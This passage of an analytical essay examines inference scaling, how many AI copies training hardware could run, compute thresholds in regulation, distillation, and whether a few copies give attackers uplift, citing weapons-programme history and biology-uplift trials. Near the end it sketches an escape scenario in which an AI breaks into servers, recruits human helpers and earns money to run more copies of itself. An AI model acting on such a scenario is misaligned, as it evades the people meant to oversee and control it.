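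The increase in tokens overstates the increase in computation needed to run the model. A model trained with a tenth of the computation typically has about a third as many parameters, so each token takes about a third of the arithmetic. Writing 14 to 25 times as many tokens would therefore take only about 4 to 8 times as many operations.

The study also found diminishing returns in every half-year period it covered, and models trained with more computation scored higher at any given number of tokens. However, the data are limited, and many of the figures for training computation are estimates by outsiders because developers rarely disclose them.

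*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers usually allow and let them submit unlimited answers. The table shows the average gain from extending the token budget.

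| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

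The two software tests had little room to improve because their usual budgets were already large. That explanation doesn't apply to HealthBench, where a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference.

These gains are probably higher than an ordinary user would get. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and a user with no answer key wouldn't know which one to pick.

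Hacking tasks benefit much more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of the longest tasks that the best recent models could finish 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones.

### Ord's case that copies become expensive

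Ord first described what this might mean for AI policy in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025). Suppose developers stop making models much bigger and instead improve results by running each model 100 times as much per task. The same chips can then handle only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level AI might cost more than the people it could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study it before it spread.

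Stealing a model would also be less useful. The thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay to run the model, which at scale would be most of the total cost. Open-weight models would matter less for the same reason.

Ord softened this part when he revised the argument for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, that October. He now expected the value of stolen and open weights to fall only "somewhat", and he made an exception for people who want help with just a few tasks, such as getting access to a biological weapon. They don't need to run the model at scale, and inference scaling lets weaker models reach the level they need, so they have more models to choose from.

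Ord has also tried to measure how much recent progress depends on longer running. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the older model he assumed it was built from. On a set of difficult maths problems, Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 points higher. Better answers of the same length accounted for 6 of those points, and reasoning up to 30 times as long accounted for the other 28. Across three tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the improvement. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and both are now old.

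Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that AI agents now use far more tokens per task partly because they do bigger tasks, which is a problem for reading the overall rise in inference this way. If a job would take a person twice as long and the AI spends twice as much on it, the AI hasn't become more expensive compared with the person. A human-equivalent copy would need more hardware only if the AI's cost rose relative to human work.

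AISI's data allow a rough check. In software and hacking, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3) performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An agent running such a model would need about 6% of an H100's top speed to use a million tokens in an hour, and about 1.4 H100s at top speed to use a billion in a 40-hour week. These figures cover arithmetic only, and agents would need less where they can reuse text they have already processed.

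So for work that today's agents can do, c is very roughly one H100 or less, even with heavy use of inference, once enough copies share the memory. It's unclear whether longer tasks need more tokens per hour of human work. AISI's round numbers suggest they do, but its fitted curves suggest token use rises no faster than human time.

### Training thresholds and "The Inference Gap"

Inference scaling is also a problem for laws that use training computation to decide which models to regulate. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below the legal thresholds, that might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much inference. He bases this on a rule of thumb that increasing inference by one order of magnitude has about the same effect as increasing pre-training by 0.7 orders of magnitude.

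The new data and Ord's example give the same exchange rate, although Ruiloba Portilla thinks the data weaken the example. Adding 1.4 powers of ten of inference for each one saved in training is equivalent to saving about 0.7 in training for each one added in inference. The data do count against the example on how far the trade can go, since performance flattened out in every period. Ord warned about such plateaus and did not recommend abandoning the thresholds.

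Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies three gaps in current rules:

- Threshold decoupling: a developer can keep training below the legal threshold and make up for it with extra inference.
- Evaluation staleness: a safety test at one inference budget says little about what the model can do later with a bigger one.
- Reasoning opacity: companies often hide a model's working from outside auditors, and the working that is visible may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

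Agents make all three worse, because a single job can involve hundreds of calls to a model, each with its own long reasoning.

Caparelli Piochi's example of the first gap is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The example shows that a model below the EU's threshold can perform as well as a leading one, but it's weaker evidence that inference compensated for less training compute, because o1 also reasons at length before answering.

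The evidence for the second gap is much better. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after testers raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow per call, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep logs of the reasoning in high-risk uses. This could work when a company runs the model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a recommended budget, which users can ignore. A limit on each call also doesn't limit how many calls someone makes.

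### Moving the gain into a cheaper model

Ord also considers the opposite case, in which developers use heavy inference during training to produce a model that takes little compute to run. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It started with a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program called that network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced much better moves than the network could choose by itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process with the improved network.

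After 40 days, the program was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Playing at that level now took only one run of the network per move instead of thousands. But the program lost most of its superhuman strength without search, so training had given the network only part of the benefit of search.

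In distillation, a model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or more expensive system. Ord thought this might let language models improve rapidly in the same way, though as of October 2025 he had not seen a lab succeed. If a lab did, the computation it used would count as training and could cross a legal threshold. However, the EU's extra duties apply only when a company puts the model on the market, so outsiders might not know how capable its internal models had become.

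Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading labs regularly distil their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. It also accuses three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. A competitor may therefore be able to copy some of an expensive model's ability without having its parameters.

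In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that high running costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, and the total cost had fallen about threefold even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year overall.

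At that rate, a hundredfold increase in running costs would disappear in two to three years. The amount of hardware needed would fall more slowly, because some of the saving comes from cheaper chips rather than fewer operations. Heavily distilled models also tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

The expensive period could be much shorter if AI speeds up AI research. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* considers an AI that matches top experts but initially costs ten times as much as they do. It suggests this stage might last three months or less.

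Some kinds of distillation don't save much computation. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's full reasoning, not just its answers, the small model learns to write at length too. In the experiments in *Scale or Reason?* (2025), models distilled this way wrote 7 to 15 times as much as ordinary models of the same size. On multiple-choice questions, a larger model that answered directly usually reached the same accuracy with less computation.

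Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they start training. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a fixed budget between a model's size, its training text and the number of attempts it makes. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same amount of computation. They found that anyone planning many attempts should train a much smaller model on much more text than the standard formula recommends. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters and did simple tasks, so the exact proportions may not hold for leading models.

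The important result for premise 2 is that smaller models need less memory. A developer who plans to use a lot of inference has a reason to build a model whose first copy fits on a cheaper machine.

### Buying one hard task

If every copy needs 100 times as much computation, an attacker who has to run 10,000 copies at once needs 100 times as many chips. This strengthens premise 2. The extra computation does much less to stop an attacker who needs only a few difficult results.

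In AISI's hacking tests, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so the last few successes cost more than the first but were still cheap. In a separate test on simulated networks, AISI found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill.

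Much larger jobs are still affordable. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. The eight-chip server that ran 64 copies of the older Kimi K3 could generate that many tokens in under a week, for about $3,800 in rent. If one copy had to generate them all in sequence, it would take about two months and cost around $35,000, even with speculative decoding. Kimi K3 might not succeed at the job, but the hardware could generate enough tokens to attempt it.

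A limit on running capacity restricts how fast someone can compute, but not the total amount. Work that takes 1,000 H100s an hour would take 10 H100s about four days, if the model fits in their memory. An attacker in a hurry could spend $3,000 to rent the 1,000 chips for that hour, and would no longer have them when an inspector arrived.

Running a model for longer doesn't get it past the plateaus, though. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each increase in tokens. On some easier tests, the smaller one gained as much or more. For the hardest tasks, a small actor's success will probably depend more on which model they can get than on how long they can afford to run it.

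## How many copies the training hardware can run afterwards

After training an AI, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of it. The chips that trained one of today's language models can run hundreds of thousands of copies, while those that trained a brain-like AI on twenty years of experience might run a few hundred. An attacker who needs 10,000 copies would already have enough chips after training the language model, but would need to get more after training the brain-like AI.

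### Counting copies of a language model

Suppose a model has P parameters and its developer trains it on D tokens in T seconds. Training takes about 6PD operations, so the hardware must run at 6PD/T operations a second. A copy that writes r tokens a second needs 2Pr. Dividing the first speed by the second gives:

copies = (6PD / T) ÷ (2Pr) = 3D / (rT)

If a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the training hardware can then run about 520,000 copies of it, each generating 10 tokens a second.

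The number of copies doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A model ten times as big takes ten times as many chips to train in the same time, but each copy also needs ten times as much hardware to run. The number of copies does depend on the amount of training text. GPT-3 was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, which would give 10,000 copies on the same assumptions. Training time matters too, because a developer who wants to finish in 10 days needs ten times the chips and can run ten times the copies afterwards.

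Developers usually train bigger models on more text. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) uses a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times as much compute to train, and the hardware used to train it can run ten times as many copies of it.

The formula assumes that chips reach the same fraction of their top speed when running a model as when training it, which they usually don't. Training reaches perhaps 40% of a chip's top speed. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for running, which would cut the 520,000 copies to somewhere between 65,000 and 390,000. Rounding the parameters to fewer bits before running the model can recover some of that loss.

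*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) avoids the assumption by starting from the speed of a real chip. Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 24,000 H100s. One H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with that model, so the whole cluster could run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each. The formula gives 1.7 million if training ran at 40% of top speed and took about eight days. Its estimate is higher because generating 2,000 tokens a second uses only 28% of an H100's top speed, rather than 40%.

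These are copies of whatever model the developer trained, and none is equivalent to a human. Llama 3 could not do a skilled person's job, however fast it ran.

### Counting copies of an AI that learns from one lifetime

For a brain-like AI, years of experience replace tokens. Suppose running one copy at human speed takes c FLOP/s, and learning takes k times as much computation as running. If the developer fits Y years of experience into T years of training, the hardware must run at kcY/T. Dividing by c gives:

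copies = k × Y / T

Twenty years of experience in one month, with k = 1, gives 240 copies.

For language models, k is about 3, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. People learn while they think, so the computation needed to run a brain already includes learning, and k would naturally be 1 for an AI that works the same way. It could be higher, perhaps 10, if a developer can discard most of what the AI needed for learning and run a much smaller finished version. The number of copies would then rise to 2,400.

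The table shows how the number of copies depends on training time, with k = 1. The last three columns give the hardware for three values of c from the range of serious estimates, assuming the chips run at top speed.

| Time to learn 20 years of experience | Copies afterwards | H100s if c = 10^14 | H100s if c = 10^15 | H100s if c = 3 × 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 300 |
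| 1 year | 20 | 2 | 20 | 6,000 |
| 1 month | 240 | 24 | 240 | 72,000 |
| 1 week | 1,040 | 104 | 1,040 | 310,000 |
| 1 day | 7,300 | 730 | 7,300 | 2.2 million |

The hardware varies 3,000-fold across each row while the number of copies stays the same, because c cancels out. If someone finds a program that needs a tenth of the computation, the developer needs a tenth of the chips for training, and those chips run the same 240 copies as before. (If someone finds the saving after training, the developer still has all the chips and can run ten times as many.)

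Byrnes guessed that training would take something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, ten H100s can run about 100 copies. They can hold only eight separate sets of parameters at his upper limit of 100 gigabytes per set, so at that size the copies would all have to share most of their parameters.

Training that takes little compute doesn't always leave a developer with hardware for only a few copies. A language model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a month, under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, would leave its developer with hardware for about 200,000 copies, because each copy of such a small model needs less than 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The count for the brain-like AI is low because that AI needs so little experience. If one copy can complete its training in 20 years, enough hardware for 240 copies can complete the same training in a month.

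### Whether twenty years fit into a month

A developer could speed up a single learner to 240 times human speed. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* describes a slower case, from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, in which a simulation running at ten times human speed would get through thirty years of learning in three. After training, the same hardware could run ten copies at human speed or one at ten times human speed. Cotra gave only 5% weight to the idea that training would take no more computation than a human lifetime of learning.

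The other way is to let many copies learn at once and merge what they have learned, as developers do when they train language models. In an example from the discussion of the "lifetime anchor", ten copies each spend an hour on something different, such as trucks, baking or sandcastles. The developer would then have to combine them into one model as good as if it had done all ten in a row. A brain has no obvious way to do this. The article assumed, as a worst case, that a brain-like algorithm couldn't do it either, and a reader asked what reason there was to think so.

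If merging fails and the chips can't run one learner much faster than a person, training takes years and the hardware can run only a few copies afterwards. Merging would let a developer with more chips finish sooner and run more copies on the day training ends.

A physical robot would be a poor source of the experience, since it can't collect 240 days' worth in one day. The developer would need simulated environments, or text and video.

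### Why Byrnes and Karnofsky differ ten-millionfold

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that raising a baby into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with a claim by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio is several hundred million.

In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. With the computation used for training, the developer could run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years) or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population by his count.

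Byrnes also assumes that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s, so the whole gap comes from the training estimates. Twenty years at that speed is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and Karnofsky's training estimate of 10^30 FLOP is 16 million times as much.

For comparison, running 520,000 copies of the language model from the first calculation for 100 days is about 143,000 copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running for a year.

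| | Training cost in copy-years |
|---|---|
| Human lifetime (Byrnes) | 20 |
| Language model, 15 trillion tokens | 143,000 |
| First human-level AI (Karnofsky) | about 300 million |

Today's methods account for a little over half of the gap, measured in powers of ten. They use about 7,000 times as many copy-years as a human lifetime, because the model trains on roughly 2,400 times as much experience and learning takes three times as much compute as running. The rest of the gap comes from Karnofsky's assumption, based on Cotra's forecast, that human-level AI will take far more training than any current model but fairly little compute to run. Finishing 10^30 FLOP in a year would take 32 million H100s at top speed, more than the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

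Byrnes has no great explanation for why brains need so little training. He mentions the researcher Carl Shulman's explanation, which is that people are undertrained. By the rules that apply to language models, something as big as a brain should train for millions of years, far longer than a human life. As a rough check, 20 tokens for each of 100 trillion synapses, at 10 tokens a second, would take about 6 million years. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is the main reason. He thinks the brain's real memory capacity is much smaller than its synapse count suggests, and he points out that people's skills often level off well before they die.

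If Shulman is right, developers of a brain-like AI would have a reason to keep training it past one lifetime. Training it for 1,000 lifetimes in a month would take 1,000 times the hardware needed for one, and that hardware could then run 240,000 copies. But at 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, the training would use 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every legal threshold. A developer that trained with little compute would therefore start with far fewer copies.

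Byrnes suspects that the ratio matters less for governance than it seems. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train such an AI, he expects the trained parameters to eventually reach the dark web, where anyone could download them. Anyone who did could immediately run as many copies as their own hardware allowed.

### Published counts

In 2023, Davidson made one of the best-known estimates. He assumed that GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train over 115 days, which requires 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and that generating a token takes 10^12 FLOP. The training hardware could then generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. He expected about 3 million copies for a successor with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, and 30 million for the one after that. The number of copies grows only because the amount of training text does,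 as in the formula above.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reports that the same essay compares this to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people. If human speed is 10 tokens a second, hardware that could run a million copies at even ten times that speed would have to be able to train on about 290 trillion tokens in 100 days, almost twenty times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. That is possible, because developers now also train models on text they generate, and the largest clusters have grown a lot.

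In *Compute Forecast*, which supports *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) estimated the number of copies from memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. The estimate covers only the 6% of a leading company's computing power that Dean expected it to spend on running AI researchers. That share could run 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, by Dean's estimate, although the summary rounds the final figure up to about a million.

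Dean's calculation also shows that the number of copies depends on how fast each one runs. A thousand of the inference chips he expected companies to have by 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The faster copies run at 30 times the speed, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated what one company could already run. They started with the 480,000 H100-equivalents they thought OpenAI was using for inference and checked the result against the number of messages ChatGPT sends. Their median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

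Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing OpenAI's daily tokens by that gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million. Denain and colleagues combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so they fall well short of human-equivalent copies.

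The same article applies the brain method to the same hardware. OpenAI could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, which at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain is enough to run about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of the other estimate of 7 million. Part of the gap arises because the 7 million work eight-hour days and the 100,000 work around the clock. Counting each of the 100,000 as three eight-hour workers raises the brain estimate to about 350,000, a twentieth of the other.

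Most of what remains comes from how little computation a language model uses per token. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that a computer with the brain's processing power could run a leading language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, while people think at about 8. Counting tokens therefore treats a fraction of a percent of a brain's computation as one person's thinking. This is reasonable for tasks the model does well, but it gives far too high a count for tasks where the model needs a hundred times as many tokens as a person or can't succeed at all.

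A newer, worldwide estimate comes from an October 2026 report by Jason Li, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Li calculated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open-weight ones. Epoch AI notes that this could exceed the number of workers in the United States.

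| Estimate | Hardware | Copies | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | 300,000 | GPT-4 at 10 tokens a second |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* | 24,000 H100s | 1.2 million | Llama 3 at 40 tokens a second |
| Amodei | Training cluster of about 2027 | Millions | Powerful AI at 10–100 times human speed |
| Dean | 6% of one company's compute in 2027 | 300,000–600,000 | AI researcher at 20 or more times human speed |
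| Denain and colleagues, tokens | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | 7 million | Eight-hour worker, on tasks GPT-5 can do |
| Denain and colleagues, brain | The same chips | 100,000 | One brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, all day |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Computation equal to the training run | About 300 million for a year | Human-level remote worker |

Forecasts for a fixed year can disagree even more. One set of calculations for human-level AI in 2030 used several methods, all with a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The estimates ranged from about 8,000 to about 6 billion copies, each writing 13 tokens a second. Both extremes assume unlikely ways of spending the money. The lowest estimate in effect keeps GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, so the extra computation all goes into a very large model that takes a lot of computation to run. The highest assumes that a token takes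 no more computation than it did with GPT-4, so all the new hardware goes into more copies.

All these counts assume that a copy uses a fixed amount of computation per task, and they fall if developers rely more on inference scaling, which uses more computation per task. They also assume that a company has no other use for its chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a company running AI researchers on its training cluster has nowhere to train the next model. It guesses that AI companies use about 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. An attacker has no customers, so this objection applies mainly to companies.

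### Hardware beyond the training cluster

The formulas count only the copies that fit on the training hardware, but a finished model can run on any hardware with enough memory. Going by Inference Magazine's split of a company's computing power, a company that stopped all its other work could run over three times as many copies as fit on its training cluster. Chips owned by others could run far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's stock of AI chips at around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used about 1.7 million. At one H100 per copy, those chips could have run about 20 million brain-like copies, even if the first developer had hardware for only 240.

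*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* turns this into a minimum number of copies for language models. A cluster used for a large training run can run a huge number of copies, while a small run leaves most of the world's chips available to rent or buy. The post estimated in 2023 that the world could run at least 23 million tokens a second of any model it could afford to train, or roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. It concluded that language models would start to transform research while each copy was still mediocre, because there would be so many copies.

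That conclusion depends on AI continuing to need enormous amounts of training data, which a brain-like AI wouldn't. If the copies are weak, 240 of them are too few to make up for it, at least until the developer gets more hardware.

A small group could rent more hardware to run more copies. At $3 an hour for each H100 and one H100 per copy, 10,000 copies cost $30,000 an hour. The group might not have the money, but the copies could earn it. Epoch AI gives $50 to $100 an hour as typical pay for a software engineer. If the first 240 copies found work at $50 an hour, they would earn $12,000 an hour, enough to rent H100s for 4,000 copies. Finding that much work without attracting attention would probably take time, which this calculation leaves out. Cloud companies also have limited spare capacity, and other customers want it.

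A commenter on one of the published counts of copies didn't think competition for chips would keep much of the world's hardware from running such an AI. If an AI can do any remote job, its developer earns more from each chip than ordinary customers do and can outbid them. If two developers have such an AI, they bid against each other, and the chips end up running one AI or the other.

Karnofsky considers a world that deliberately runs very few human-level AIs. Shulman describes that world as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single escaped AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit human helpers and earn money to run more copies.

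Still, a limit on running capacity could constrain a group whose training hardware can run relatively few copies. The developer of a large language model owns enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies before training ends, and authorities who missed the training cluster would probably miss the copies too. A group that trained a brain-like AI on 24 H100s can run 240 copies if c is 10^14 FLOP/s. To run 10,000, it would have to rent about 1,000 H100s, roughly forty times as many as it started with, for about $3,000 an hour in total.

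## What a few copies add to what hired experts can do

Running ten human-equivalent copies is much like hiring ten skilled people who work from home. Thousands of companies, governments, gangs and sects could afford to hire that many, yet hardly any have caused mass deaths. If a few copies are no more dangerous than a few recruits, an attacker would need far more than ten copies to do something new, and premise 3 (serious harm takes many copies) would be true.

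This is a reasonable place to start, but it assumes that an AI copy is much like a human recruit and that mass harm is rare because it is difficult. The main reason may be that so few people want to cause it.

### How a copy differs from a recruit

| | Hired expert | Human-equivalent copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $50–100 for a software engineer | $3 if it needs one H100, $900 if it needs 300 |
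| Hours per week | About 40 | 168 |
| Breadth | One or two specialities | Probably many |
| Speed | Human | Human by definition, possibly much faster |
| Secrecy | May talk | Silent on a private machine, visible to the host on a rented service |
| Refusal | May refuse or go to the police | Depends on the model and who controls it |
| Hands | Two | None |

Running a copy that fits on one H100 continuously for a year costs about $26,000, and the copy works more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee. If a copy needs 300 H100s, hiring people is much cheaper.

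Speed could be a big advantage or none. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but Ord points out that models might be slower than people if they reach human level by reasoning at great length. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the time a project spends waiting for deliveries and experiments. If a job takes 1,000 hours of thought and 1,000 hours of waiting, a copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person cuts the total from 2,000 hours to 1,020.

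Secrecy may matter more than either. If each recruit has a 5% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 64%. Twenty copies running on the attacker's own machine won't tell a friend about the plan or reconsider taking part, unless their developer has trained them to object.

### States, and a cult that had scientists

A few copies add least to a state with a weapons programme. It may already employ thousands of scientists, with laboratories and legal protection, so ten more would barely change what it can do. A state with few experts or a group that has trouble recruiting would gain more.

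Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, is the best-known example of a group that wanted to kill large numbers of people and had some of the expertise to do it. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then did doctoral work in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

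Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult's chemical weapons were deadlier. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*).

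*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructed the cult's biological and chemical weapons programmes, partly from interviews with members in prison. When the study came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (GSN, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He thought chemistry was more forgiving for people with the right training.

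The case is decent evidence that money and a few trained scientists aren't enough. Bleek describes a series of obstacles, several of which could have stopped the biological attacks by themselves. If a copy had helped the cult past one obstacle, the cult would still have faced the next.

But a copy might have fixed many of the cult's problems. Bleek blames the cult's failure about equally on its bungling and on the difficulty of the work. The leaders had short attention spans and gave little thought to technical problems. Their chief biologist had trained on viruses, while the programme worked with bacteria. One patient adviser with knowledge of both might have helped more than several more recruits like the ones they had.

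The cult also kept trying after each failure, and the authorities missed a chance to stop it. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

The cult was unusual, and there are few other cases to compare it with. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread weapons of this kind, the cult's and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. The historical record therefore mostly shows that few groups have tried, and it is weak evidence about how often a competent group would succeed.

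### A lone person in a laboratory

A lone person has no recruits, so adding even one copy is a large change. Copies could also increase the number of people able to attempt a mass-casualty attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people have the skills for such an attack and that one person in a million wants to carry one out. If the skills and the desire are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. If AI gives the skills to 100 million people, the expected number is 100.

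This calculation depends on whether AI can supply the skills. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do with AI than without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet along with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without a teacher, on five tasks that ranged from measuring liquids to producing a harmless virus.

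Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In growing cells, 69% of the AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and AI users had a higher success rate at almost every intermediate step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have more than doubled people's chances or reduced them.

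The trial couldn't narrow that down because so few people completed the core tasks. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the actual completion rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The results may overstate what real attackers could do, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. They may also understate it, because the models are now more than a year old and many participants used them poorly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

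Some people took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found another cause. The models had often given wrong advice. On one task, 60 of the AI users got far enough to request materials, but only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

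That figure is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who got a good plan may have been more capable to begin with. But the finding matters because better models can fix bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit skill" covers very different abilities. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience, but Jia and colleagues doubt that an attacker would always need to do it. The 2025 trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, but very few completed the whole core sequence.

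### Planning on a computer

AI has helped novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the novices' score rose from about 5% to 17% with AI, which is still poor. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts weren't allowed to use AI and had at most 30 minutes per question.

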